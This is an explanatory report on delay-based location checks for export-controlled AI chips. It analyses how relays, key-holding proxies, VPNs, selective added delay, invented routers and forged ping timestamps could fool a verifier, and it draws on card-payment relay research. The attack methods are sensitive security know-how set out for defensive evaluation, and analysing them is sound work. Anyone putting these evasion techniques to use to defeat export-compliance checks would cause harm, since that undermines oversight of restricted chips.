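# Relay and proxy attacks on delay-based location checks for AI chips

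## What does a delay test prove about where a chip is?

AI chips are processors built to train and run AI models. The United States uses export controls to restrict sales of the most advanced ones to China, Russia and some other countries, but officials have few ways of knowing where a chip ends up after it leaves the exporter. In the 2025 Transformer news article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the usual smuggling route. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them on to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000.

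In a delay-based location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the elapsed time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

Other ways of locating a machine are far more precise than measuring delay. Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (IAPS, 2024) compares them. A satellite-navigation (GPS) receiver gives a position to within 3 to 100 metres, and methods that use nearby phone masts or wifi networks are accurate to within 50 to 500 metres in most urban areas. But the chip's owner can fake the signals and records that both depend on, and one research team built a working GPS spoofer for about $200. Delay measurements are accurate only to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres, which is usually too coarse to find a building but often good enough to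 tell whether a chip is in Japan or China.

### The exchange, step by step

The verifier, which might be the manufacturer or a government agency, decides whether a chip is in a permitted place. The operator holds the chip and controls the computer around it and the network connection. Most operators will be honest, but the check exists for the ones who are not, so the analysis assumes the operator may cheat.

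The verifier sets up landmark servers, which are trusted machines at known locations. A landmark generates a challenge, which is a random number too long to guess, then records the time and sends the challenge to the chip. The chip signs the number with its device key, a secret that identifies this one chip and should never leave it. Only a holder of the key can compute a valid signature, but others can check the signature without the key. The chip sends the signature back to the landmark, which records the time again and checks that the signature is valid. The round-trip time is the interval between the two clock readings.

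The signature, the unpredictable challenge and the landmark's clock each prevent a simple fraud. Without the signature, any computer near the landmark could reply and pass for the chip. If the operator could predict the challenge, a chip in Shanghai could sign it the day before, and a machine near the landmark could return the stored answer immediately. The landmark must do the timing because the operator controls the chip's surroundings and could feed the chip a false time. IAPS describes a variant in which the chip sends a message containing the current time, but says the landmark's timekeeping should be enough on its own.

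An attestation is a signed proof of a device's identity and state. Current AI chips already have much of what attestation requires. IAPS points to security modules in NVIDIA and AMD chips that could probably produce attestations after a firmware update.

The distance is a matter of arithmetic. Write *t* for the round-trip time, *v* for the top speed of the signal, and *d* for the distance between the landmark and whatever produced the signature. The challenge has to travel at least *d* on the way out and the signature at least *d* on the way back, so 2*d* can be no more than *v* × *t*. That gives the distance bound:

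*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. One millisecond of round-trip time therefore corresponds to 100 kilometres of distance.

The bound holds even if the verifier knows very little about the journey. The two legs may follow different routes and take different times, the chip may take a while to compute the signature, and network equipment may queue the message. These delays add to *t*, which makes the bound larger and less informative but not false. The bound can fail if the signal travels faster than *v*. Radio through air and light through a vacuum travel at nearly 300,000 kilometres a second, so an operator with such a link might be able to place the chip outside a bound computed for fibre.

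### Osaka, Tokyo and Shanghai

In an IAPS example based on public network measurements, a Japanese company buys a controlled chip and installs it in central Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. Data centres in the two cities have an average one-way delay of 4.665 milliseconds, or 9.33 milliseconds for a round trip, so the chip can be at most 933 kilometres from Osaka. This limit is more than twice the true distance of about 400 kilometres, but IAPS still concludes from it that the chip is not plausibly in China.

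IAPS says in a footnote that a chip in North Korea is theoretically possible on these numbers, but discounts the possibility because the country's connections to the global internet are so poor that a reply to Osaka in under 5 milliseconds would be extremely unlikely. That judgement is sensible, but it is based on the state of North Korea's networks and not on the formula, which excludes only locations outside the circle.

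In the second case, the company resells the chip to a restricted Chinese buyer, who installs it in Shanghai. The one-way time to Osaka is now 24.24 milliseconds, and the bound grows to 4,848 kilometres, roughly three and a half times the real distance. A circle of that radius around Osaka includes Shanghai, but also Seoul, Manila and Tokyo. IAPS says only that the verifier cannot rule out China and should investigate further.

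Both figures illustrate the geometry using ordinary pings between data centres, in which no AI chip signed a challenge. In a working system, the measured delay would also include the time a chip takes to receive the challenge and sign it.

A 9.33-millisecond reply proves that whatever signed the challenge was within 933 kilometres of Osaka, because a signal from further away would have needed more time. The slow reply from Shanghai proves almost nothing, since a chip in its licensed rack in Tokyo could produce the same reading if the network were slow. Internet traffic seldom takes the direct path. IAPS gives the example of a packet from Moscow to New York that might go through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and cover 11,050 kilometres instead of 7,500. It also reports that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 349 between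 Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times further away. For a round trip of 356 milliseconds, the formula gives a bound of 35,600 kilometres. No two points on the Earth's surface are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so a round trip above 200 milliseconds doesn't rule out any location.

An operator can make a nearby chip look remote by holding back its reply for as long as it likes, but it cannot make the chip sign a number that has not yet arrived.

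For this reason, IAPS proposes a hard limit on reply time, called the threshold. If a reply takes longer, the verifier treats the chip as possibly being in a restricted place. If the nearest restricted territory is *R* kilometres from the landmark and signals travel at fibre speed, a threshold just under *R*/100 milliseconds keeps the whole circle of possible locations outside that territory. Most thresholds will leave some slack beyond the fastest honest reply, and a relay can use that extra time without being detected.

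The threshold also determines how many landmarks the scheme needs. North America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe are far from China and Russia, so several landmarks in each would probably be enough. In East Asia and Eastern Europe, IAPS expects the scheme to need one for each major city or subregion. In 2024, IAPS estimated that the scheme would need several dozen landmarks at most and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher figure is small compared with the $1 billion of NVIDIA chips that reached China in three months, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer.

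A verifier who applies a delay threshold strictly will sometimes suspect an honest operator because of a congested line. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, accept this and would use the delay check only as a continuous first line of detection, with anomalies triggering a video inspection or a visit. They also note that, whatever the threshold, the check offers little visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because a boxed chip does not respond.

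### An intermediary between the landmark and the chip

The delay test shows that something within 933 kilometres of Osaka signed the challenge. The argument so far has assumed that the signer was the chip, and a dishonest operator would attack that assumption.

Suppose again that the chip is in Shanghai, but its papers still list its location as Tokyo. The operator puts another computer in Tokyo and arranges for the landmark's messages to go there first. The result of the delay test then depends on what that computer can do.

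A relay can only pass messages along. Suppose a landmark in Osaka sends a challenge to a relay in Tokyo. The relay forwards the challenge to the real chip in Shanghai, the chip signs it, and the relay sends the signed answer back to Osaka. The landmark times the whole trip, so the relay cannot make the chip appear closer than it is, and the detour usually adds delay. The distance bound still applies to the chip because the chip signed the challenge.

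A key-holding proxy is a computer that can produce an acceptable answer by itself because it has either the chip's device key or a substitute that the verifier accepts. It signs the challenge in Tokyo and replies at once. The landmark records a time close to 9.33 milliseconds and finds a valid signature. The distance bound is correct here too, but it applies only to the proxy. The timing would be the same if the chip were in Shanghai or switched off.

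A delay test therefore shows where a chip is only if the key is inside that chip and nowhere else. IAPS states explicitly that the chip must be able to keep its secret key confidential from adversaries, but its report concentrates on geography and leaves for later work where the keys should be stored and which protocol should use them. That was reasonable for an introductory paper, but its conclusions about distance depend on engineering that it did not examine.

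The level of concern depends on who operates the chip. IAPS borrows a scale of three adversaries from earlier work by Aarne, Fist and Withers. A minimally adversarial operator spends little on cheating and is very afraid of being caught, and IAPS gives American technology companies as the example. A covertly adversarial operator, such as an international shell company, will spend substantial sums but still wants to avoid being caught. An openly adversarial operator, such as a hostile state's intelligence agency, will spend very large sums and does not mind being caught. Networked computers routinely forward messages, so even a minimally adversarial operator could set up a relay. Extracting a secret key from a chip designed to protect it is much harder, and openly adversarial operators are the most likely to try.

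Even a flawless result does not show who is using the chip. A firm in China can rent time on processors that have never left Malaysia, and American regulators cover such rentals under separate rules on remote access.

### The Chip Security Act

These questions became more urgent as Congress considered the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of the House bill. By November 2026, the Senate had added the Act to its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). At the start of December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the final package. People familiar with the talks told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to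 tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that his was the last approval the Act needed and that its text had changed little. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final defence bill and Congress had not yet passed it, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act does not prescribe a delay test. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and periodic on-site audits would count. Infobae,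 an Argentine news site, also lists sworn company declarations and signalling systems in which the processor reports its position when it connects. It cites MIT Technology Review for the view that signalling is the hardest option to evade, and for a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that it is also the cheapest. According to The Standard's summary, the bill would also require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

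In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill, saying its requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, though they "never put anything in writing" (Infobae gives his words in Spanish). NVIDIA has not confirmed this.

The objection that delay-based verification is unworkable is weaker than the objection that it is untested. Transformer reports that the method was successfully demonstrated on NVIDIA H100 chips in servers rented from Google's cloud service, and Avellar and Grunewald say regulators could put it in place in about a year. But although they rate its effectiveness high, they also call it "novel", meaning that nobody currently uses it to verify export controls. And a demonstration that a chip can answer a ping when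 its operator cooperates does not show how well the check would work against an operator who wants to deceive it.

### What NVIDIA has published about Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive was due to testify in Congress, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing ("neoclouds") to use its own tool, Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA describes it as a secure tool for verifying the location and identity of customers' products for export compliance (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The company says that it already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and that staff will keep checking customer sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* explains that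 the tool is meant to support audits by the Commerce Department.

NVIDIA has published very little about how the tool locates a chip. The most specific account dates from December 2025, before the tool's release, when an unnamed NVIDIA official said the software would use communication delays with NVIDIA-run servers to approximate a chip's location, according to TRT World. This description matches the delay method but omits most of what an outsider would need to judge it, including the number of servers, the threshold and which end of the connection does the timing. In its own post that month, NVIDIA presented the service as optional and stressed that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology.

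NVIDIA's technical documents describe the identity half of such a check in some detail. According to its engineering post of May 2026, a small program called an agent runs on the customer's machine and collects measurements from the GPU, signed with certificates held on the device. A separate NVIDIA service compares them with expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. The agent also stores the address of a "nonce" service, according to NVIDIA's *Usage* page. A nonce is a fresh number for one-time use, so the basic components of a challenge appear to be present. This proof of identity, called attestation, works only on the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On the older Hopper chips, which include the H100, the tool monitors only health and inventory. Without a signature, a timing measurement could locate only a computer that claims to have a particular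 chip.

The same documents contain little about location. They refer to "compute zones", which NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* defines as groups of machines in similar places, such as data centres, states or countries. The customer assigns machines to zones by typing in an optional label at enrolment, and can overwrite it later. The version 1.9 release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* documentation list a data field renamed from "geoLocation" to "location", so the service does store a position of some kind, but the field name doesn't show where the value comes from. Neither the engineering post, the user guide nor the command reference describes a timing test.

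The November announcement did not fill the gap. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), NVIDIA gave neither a start date nor the exact method for verifying location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that NVIDIA disclosed no penalties for operators who don't comply.

The missing detail affects any assessment of relays and proxies. If auditors rely on the zone label, a dishonest operator needs neither, because they can just enter the wrong country. If the tool uses servers that NVIDIA controls to time signed replies, its value depends on how tight the time limit is and whether anything other than the chip can sign.

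## What happens when a relay forwards the challenge to a chip abroad?

Cryptography alone cannot stop a relay in Tokyo from forwarding challenges to a chip in Shanghai. Encrypting the exchange doesn't help, because a relay can forward a message without being able to read it. Making the landmark prove its identity to the chip wouldn't help either. In *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems*, Bengio, Brassard and colleagues (1991) rejected that remedy for identity cards because cheats can forward messages in both directions. But the relay still needs time to send each challenge to Shanghai and return the response.

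### The shortest route through a relay

Suppose the relay is *a* kilometres from the landmark and *b* kilometres from the chip, and the direct distance from the landmark to the chip is *d*. The challenge travels *a* and then *b*, and the signature covers the same two legs on the way back. The relay spends a total time *h* handling the two messages, and the chip spends a time *s* signing. If no signal travels faster than *v*, the round-trip time is at least

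*t* ≥ 2*a*/*v* + 2*b*/*v* + *h* + *s*

A journey through a third point is never shorter than the direct one. Mathematicians call this the triangle inequality, and here it means that *a* + *b* ≥ *d*. Neither *h* nor *s* can be negative, so leaving them out gives

*t* ≥ 2(*a* + *b*)/*v* ≥ 2*d*/*v*

and therefore *d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2. This is the same distance bound as for a direct exchange, and the relay's position does not appear in it. Wherever the operator puts the relay, the circle around the landmark still contains the chip.

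The relay's position only determines how much time it adds to the round trip, which is 2(*a* + *b* − *d*)/*v*. The added time is zero if the relay is on the shortest line between the landmark and the chip, and positive everywhere else. Using a chain of relays, or different relays for the outward and return journeys, doesn't help the operator, because each journey must still cover at least *d*.

A verifier shouldn't rely on the handling time *h* to reveal a relay. *Distance-bounding protocols*, a set of lecture slides on card security by Kuhn, Hancke and colleagues, describes radio relays that add only a few tens of microseconds, equivalent to a few kilometres of fibre. Distance causes the only delay that the operator cannot eliminate.

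*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because a dishonest host can only lengthen it.

### Relays in Tokyo, Fukuoka and Osaka

The table applies the inequality to a chip in Shanghai and a landmark in Osaka. The distances are the shortest over the Earth's surface between city centres, rounded to the nearest 5 kilometres. The times are for a straight fibre with no handling or signing time, so they are the shortest the operator could achieve with fibre.

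| Position of the relay | Landmark to relay | Relay to chip | Total one way | Least one-way time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 395 km | 1,760 km | 2,155 km | 10.8 ms |
| Fukuoka | 485 km | 880 km | 1,365 km | 6.8 ms |
| Beside the Osaka landmark | 0 km | 1,365 km | 1,365 km | 6.8 ms |
| No relay | – | – | 1,365 km | 6.8 ms |

Suppose the verifier accepts delays of up to 5 milliseconds each way. The landmark can time only the whole trip, so in practice the limit is 10 milliseconds for the round trip. The relay in Tokyo needs at least 21.6 milliseconds, so it fails. Moving the relay next to the landmark cuts the round trip to 13.6 milliseconds, which is still too slow. A relay in Fukuoka would take about the same time, because the city lies almost exactly on the line from Osaka to Shanghai, and no relay position gives a shorter round trip.

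A real relay would probably be much slower. The public network delay that IAPS used for Osaka to Shanghai was 24.24 milliseconds one way, more than three times the ideal figure.

A verifier in Osaka would want a limit slightly below the round figure of 5 milliseconds, which corresponds to a radius of 1,000 kilometres. That circle comfortably excludes Shanghai but includes Vladivostok and the north-eastern tip of China's Jilin province, about 960 kilometres away. The verifier has little room to lower the limit, because an honest chip in Tokyo already needs 9.33 of the 10 milliseconds for the network alone, leaving 0.67 for signing. A second landmark in Tokyo would remove the conflict, because the honest chip's reply would travel only a few kilometres.

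In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) simulated a relay against a different kind of location check, in which the chip has a built-in 5G radio and answers through a nearby base station. They placed relays of up to 2,500 kilometres between the chip and the base station and ran 20,000 checks at each distance. The median round trip rose from 3.9 to 28.9 milliseconds, or 10 microseconds for each kilometre of relay, as the inequality predicts for fibre. The verifier rejected every reply once the relay reached 300 kilometres.

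The simulation modelled the relay as a fixed fibre delay, so the slope is not independent evidence. The useful finding is that the rest of the system did not hide this delay, but that result depends on the network, which here was a simulated cell with one chip and no other traffic.

### Why a VPN does not help

Many websites guess a visitor's country by looking up the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet) in a database. A virtual private network (VPN) defeats the lookup by sending the visitor's traffic through a server in another country, so the website receives that server's address instead. IAPS lists VPNs among the tools that can defeat location checks based on addresses and other network records, and cites a demonstration of such an attack that cost less than $120.

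An operator could send the landmark's traffic through a VPN server in Tokyo in the same way, so that every message appeared to come from a Japanese address. The distance calculation doesn't use the address, so changing it would not affect the result. The server would be a relay with the same *a* and *b* as any other computer in Tokyo, and the detour through it would delay the reply.

Rajaraman and colleagues reach a similar result for a more elaborate attack, in which an operator in a restricted region sets up a fake base station that broadcasts the identity of an approved one. Under their scheme, the verifier would compare the chip's report with the phone company's records, so the operator would have to forward the traffic through the genuine base station to make the two match. The fake station would then be one end of a relay, and the added delay would expose it. They have specified this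 cross-check but not simulated it.

### Five assumptions behind the inequality

The derivation uses very little physics, but it takes several things about the protocol for granted.

The calculation assumes that the device key is only in the chip. If a proxy in Tokyo also held the key, it could answer the challenge itself, and the leg *b* would disappear from the calculation. Rajaraman and colleagues assume that the operator controls the host software, the network, the power supply and the chip's physical surroundings, but that the chip's package resists tampering. Without some assumption of this kind, there is no lower limit on the reply time.

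*Nobody can predict the challenge.* A recorded answer fails because it is a signature on an old number, and the landmark has just sent a new one. Bengio and colleagues make this point about identity cards, where cheats must work in real time and the answers they collect are worthless once an exchange is over. However, a new number can still be predictable, like the next value of a simple counter.

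Predictable challenges are a practical problem in payment systems. Drimer and Murdoch (2007) found in *Keep your enemies close* that most commands a British payment terminal sent to a bank card were predictable, so a thief could fetch the card's replies in advance. Timing the replies was therefore informative only at the steps where the terminal included a random number.

The landmark times the signed reply itself. If it instead timed an ordinary ping, which any networked computer can answer, and collected the signature in a separate message a second later, a relay in Tokyo could answer the ping and fetch the signature from Shanghai without adding to the measured delay. Both results would look valid, but the delay would be the relay's and the signature would be the Shanghai chip's.

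Alpay and Alpay used 168 measuring points on the public internet to place a rented NVIDIA B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre, an impressive result for a cooperative host. But the measuring points timed a connection to an open port on the server, so the test located whatever answered at that port, which may not have been the chip. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that network timing alone is vulnerable to a proxy, and they add a separate test to identify the chip.

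The check assumes that the landmark has the clock and is where the verifier thinks it is. A wrong address for the landmark does as much damage as a false clock, because it puts the circle in the wrong place. One of the 169 initial measuring points in the B200 test reported a round trip of under a millisecond, but its registered location was too far away for that to be physically possible. Alpay and Alpay discarded that point because it disagreed with all the others. A verifier that relies only on the nearest landmark would have no other measurements to compare.

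The 5-millisecond limit assumes that no signal travels faster than light in fibre. Light in a vacuum would cover the direct route from Osaka to Shanghai in about 4.5 milliseconds, so the limit stops the best relay only if its signals have to use fibre. The relay in Tokyo would fail even at vacuum speed, since its 2,155-kilometre route would take 7.2 milliseconds.

### The mafia fraud

Drimer and Murdoch trace the idea behind relay attacks to 1976, when Conway described how someone who doesn't know the rules of chess could hold their own against a grandmaster. The novice challenges two grandmasters to games by post and copies each one's moves to the other, and so either beats one of them or draws with both.

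Cryptographers took up the problem in the 1980s, after Adi Shamir and others devised identification schemes that let a person prove possession of a secret without revealing it. Shamir said he could use a card with such a scheme in a mafia-owned shop a million times and the owners still couldn't impersonate him. In *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol* (1987), Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio showed how the owners could impersonate him, and named the attack the mafia fraud after his remark.

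A customer pays for a meal in a restaurant run by a gang while the gang's accomplice chooses a diamond at an honest jeweller's. The jeweller's equipment sends questions to the accomplice's card, which passes them by radio to the restaurant. The restaurant puts them to the customer's card and sends the answers back, so the jeweller concludes that the accomplice is the customer. The gang doesn't need to break the cryptography or learn the secret on the customer's card. The answers prove that the owner of the secret is responding, but the jeweller also takes them as proof that the owner is in the shop.

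Unlike the restaurant customer, who was the gang's innocent victim, a chip smuggler has the chip and wants the fraud to succeed. Bengio and colleagues call fraud with a willing cardholder "terrorist fraud", and illustrate it with a person who helps someone else enter a country by answering the border officer's questions remotely. The smuggler's cooperation would be a serious problem if the smuggler could hand over the key or something equivalent, but as long as the chip gives out only signatures, the smuggler can do no more than the gang could.

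Bengio and colleagues proposed stopping both frauds by keeping the card in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, until the identification was over. This might work at a shop counter, but a verifier cannot do it with a chip in a distant data centre because it can reach the chip only through the operator's network.

### Timing one bit at a time

Measuring the round-trip time was a more practical defence. Drimer and Murdoch credit Beth and Desmedt with first proposing it, and Brands and Chaum with the first concrete protocol, presented at a conference in 1993 and published in *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1994). The term "distance bounding" now covers any protocol that combines cryptographic proof of identity with a limit on distance.

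Brands and Chaum had to deal with the time the cryptography takes. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a card that needs 10,000 clock cycles to compute an answer, which is 1 millisecond at 10 megahertz. The verifier could subtract this from the measured time, but a cheap card's internal clock may be wrong by 10%. In the resulting error of 0.1 milliseconds, a radio signal could travel to a point 15 kilometres away and back, so the error is far too large for checking that a card is inside a terminal.

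Their solution was to take the slow calculations out of the timed part:

1. The card chooses a string of secret random bits and commits to them, which means that it sends the verifier a sealed version that it cannot change later.
2. The verifier sends one random challenge bit. The card immediately combines it with its next secret bit and returns the result, which is 0 if the two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. The verifier times this exchange and repeats it many times.
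3. The card opens its commitment and signs the challenge bits that it received. The verifier checks that everything matches.

A relay that waits for the distant chip to answer will reply too late. If it answers on its own, it has to guess the chip's secret bit in each round and will be right half the time, so its chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million. The relay could also send the chip made-up challenges in advance to extract the secret bits, but the chip would then sign those challenges, and the verifier would detect that they differed from its own.

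Hancke and Kuhn published a simpler version in 2005 in which the card looks up each answer in one of two prepared lists, depending on the challenge bit. It needs no final signature and tolerates transmission errors better. But a relay gains more here by sending the card made-up challenges in advance. On average, half of them will match the verifier's challenges, and the relay can guess the answers to the rest, so it answers correctly three-quarters of the time. The verifier compensates by running more rounds. With 64 rounds, the relay's chance of answering every one correctly is about one in 100 million.

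### The relay against Chip and PIN

Banks did not regard relay attacks as urgent. Drimer and Murdoch built a relay for Chip and PIN, the British card-payment system, because some people believed that the engineering would make one too expensive. They used a modified payment terminal, a counterfeit card and two laptops connected by radio, and the hardware cost less than $500. With the consent of the shopkeeper and the cardholder, they completed a real purchase at a working terminal, and the BBC programme *Watchdog* broadcast a demonstration in February 2007.

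The attack succeeded because the equipment tolerated long delays. In a separate test with a handheld reader that banks issued for online banking, the relay worked reliably even when Drimer and Murdoch added three seconds to each reply. In three seconds, a signal travelling at the speed of light could reach a card 450,000 kilometres away, further than the Moon, and return.

Shortening the time allowed for a smart card's reply is at best a partial remedy for relay attacks. A calculation on the card might take 100 milliseconds, so a thief who ran the card's clock 1% faster would gain a millisecond, long enough for a signal to travel another 300 kilometres. A thief could also gain time by getting the terminal to send its random number at the start of a message instead of the end, because the relay could then forward the number while the rest of the message was still arriving. At the slow speed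 of a card connection, this would gain 27 milliseconds.

Drimer and Murdoch then built a distance-bounding circuit based on the Hancke–Kuhn protocol. It timed each exchange at 25 nanoseconds, which limits the card's distance to 3.75 metres, and most of the extra cost was in the terminal rather than the card. At the time, the British payments association said it knew of no relay attacks on Chip and PIN in the UK. Drimer and Murdoch thought this was because easier frauds were available, and they expected criminals to turn to relays as banks blocked those.

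The card industry later adopted much looser timing checks. Kuhn and colleagues describe the relay protection that Mastercard specified in 2016 for contactless payments, which times the exchange of two 32-bit random numbers in units of 0.1 milliseconds. They complain that the specification doesn't clearly define when to start and stop the timer. They also examined a contactless card sold for uses such as door access and found 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds of slack, which left an uncertainty of about 15 kilometres.

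### From metres to hundreds of kilometres

A precision of 15 kilometres is too coarse for a door lock, since a thief can easily work within that distance, but it would be far more precise than a location check on an AI chip needs to be. The best relay between Osaka and Shanghai exceeds the 10-millisecond limit by 3.6 milliseconds, 18 times the largest timing error in that card.

A chip check can avoid the most awkward parts of distance bounding by sending the whole challenge in one message and waiting for a complete signature, because modern networks transmit short messages almost instantly. The reply in the simulation by Rajaraman and colleagues is 103 bytes, which takes less than a microsecond to send at a gigabit per second and adds under 100 metres to the distance bound. The cryptographic step in their design takes about 10 microseconds, which adds about another kilometre. The verifier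 can leave both delays in the total. An operator then gains nothing by speeding up the chip, because the verifier never subtracted an expected signing time.

The network is a much larger source of error for chips than for cards. A card terminal connects to the card through a few centimetres of metal, so genuine replies always take almost the same time. A message would take about 4 milliseconds to travel from Osaka to Tokyo and back over a straight fibre, but the measured average is 9.33 milliseconds. Indirect routes and network equipment account for the other 5 milliseconds or so, which is enough time for a signal to reach a place more than 500 kilometres further away and return.

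## Can manipulated delays move the estimated location?

An operator can delay a chip's replies by a different amount for each landmark. Most methods of locating a computer on the internet combine delays from several landmarks into a single most likely position, the best-fit location, and the operator can often shift that position by adding delay. If the verifier instead accepts only replies that arrive within a time limit, added delay can only make the chip fail the check.

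### Three landmarks and two rules

Suppose a chip is in the middle of a restricted country that extends 200 kilometres in every direction, but the chip's papers list its location as a site 600 kilometres to the east. The verifier has landmarks 800 kilometres north and south of the chip, and a third 700 kilometres east, just beyond the claimed site. For simplicity, assume that signals travel in straight lines at fibre speed and that the chip signs instantly, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to 100 kilometres of distance.

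| Landmark | Reply from the chip | Reply expected from the claimed site | Reply after the operator adds delay | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 8 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms | 6 ms |
| South | 8 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms | 6 ms |
| East | 7 ms | 1 ms | 7 ms | 5 ms |

If the operator does nothing, the three circles share only one point, the chip's true position. To imitate the claimed site perfectly, the operator would have to add 2 milliseconds for the northern and southern landmarks and remove 6 for the eastern one, but it can only add delay.

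The circles now overlap in an area of about 160,000 square kilometres, stretching from the chip to the claimed site. The centre of this area is about 230 kilometres east of the chip and outside the restricted country, which is enough to mislead a verifier that takes the centre as the best-fit location.

Under the threshold rule, the verifier checks whether any reply was too fast to have come from the restricted country. The eastern landmark is 500 kilometres from the border, so it accepts only replies that arrive in just under 5 milliseconds or less. The chip's reply takes at least 7 milliseconds, and adding delay only makes it slower. An honest chip at the claimed site would answer the eastern landmark in 1 millisecond and pass. Its replies to the other two landmarks would be too slow, but the rule requires only one fast reply.

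Added delay can only enlarge the circles, so the enlarged overlap still contains the chip. The verifier goes wrong only when it treats the centre of the overlap as the chip's location. It could safely combine all three delays if it checked whether any part of the overlap lay in restricted territory.

Another common method picks the point whose distances to the landmarks best match the readings, and an operator can sometimes fool it completely. If the third landmark were 400 kilometres west of the chip instead of 700 kilometres east, the operator could raise all three readings to 10 milliseconds, which corresponds to 1,000 kilometres. The claimed site is the only point exactly that far from all three landmarks, so the method would choose it.

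### How far added delay moves an estimate

*Dude, where's that IP?* (Gill, Ganjali and colleagues, 2010) tested selective delay against constraint-based geolocation (CBG), which returns the centre of the area where the landmarks' distance limits overlap. Each landmark first measures its delays to the other landmarks to work out how delay relates to distance on its own connections. Without an attack, the average error is between 78 and 182 kilometres.

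The researchers took measurements from 50 computers on PlanetLab, an international research network. Each computer took a turn as the target, with the other 49 as landmarks. The researchers then simulated an attempt to move each target to 50 false locations, 40 in the United States and 10 outside North America, making 2,500 attempts in all. For each landmark, the simulated attacker calculated how much further away the false location was than the true one and increased the delay by the time light in fibre would take to cover the difference.

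When the false location was in North America, the estimate missed it by a median of 1,143 kilometres. The median miss fell to 671 kilometres if the cheat knew each landmark's formula for converting delay into distance. Even with these errors, the three targets in Canada appeared to be in the United States in 65% of attempts without the formulas and 89% with them. The cheat could not move the estimate to the false locations on other continents, where the smallest miss was 4,947 kilometres.

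IAPS summarises the study as showing that such attacks can move a location by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. This overstates the attack's accuracy, because the 74% applies to attempted moves of less than 1,000 kilometres, and the median miss grew by about 700 metres for every kilometre attempted.

Gill and colleagues also defined detection narrowly. They assumed the verifier would discard any result whose overlap exceeded a million square kilometres, roughly the area of Texas and California combined. With longer moves included, only 36% of attempts passed this test. Knowing the landmarks' formulas made the cheat more accurate but easier to catch, because it added more delay, which enlarged the overlap further, and only 17% of those attempts passed.

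Short moves matter most for export controls, because a chip may be close to a border. IAPS gives the example of a chip in Kaliningrad, Russia, whose owner says it is in Gdansk, Poland, about 100 kilometres away. An area limit the size of two large American states would not help detect that false claim.

An operator could also add the same delay for every landmark. This enlarges the area of possible locations until it includes the permitted country, and IAPS thinks it would work almost as well as selective delay. That is true only if the verifier accepts any chip that *might* be in the permitted country. IAPS notes that some proposals for checking where cloud companies store data work this way. Such a test would be useless against smuggling, because a slow enough reply is consistent with every location on Earth.

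Gill and colleagues found that studying the route messages take, as well as their delays, can make a location check easier to fool. Some methods estimate the position of each router on the way to the target. These methods are more accurate when everyone is honest, but an operator with a large network of its own can invent routers and the delays between them. In 880 simulated attacks, such an operator placed North American targets within 680 kilometres of the false location half the time, and made European targets appear to be in the United States in every attempt. The attacks halved the median area of uncertainty, rather than enlarging it in a way that would reveal them.

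### Pings that appear to return early

In Gill and colleagues' experiments, the cheat could only add delay to the landmarks' measurements. *Accurate Manipulation of Delay-based Internet Geolocation* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2017) showed that a cheat could often remove delay as well, because of how location services measured it.

Many services used ping, the standard tool for timing a message to another computer and back. Some versions of ping write the sending time in the message and read it back from the reply, so an attacker can change it to a later time and make the round trip look shorter. Other versions keep the sending time in memory but send messages with predictable contents at regular intervals, so an attacker can learn the timing and send a reply before the message arrives. Traceroute, a tool that lists the routers along a path, has similar weaknesses.

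The researchers used recorded delays between 144 PlanetLab computers. They chose 122 as landmarks and 51 as cheats, with some serving as both, and had each cheat try to appear at 50 false locations. In half of the 2,550 attempts, the false location was at least 7,600 kilometres from the true one. The table gives their results against CBG for four kinds of cheat.

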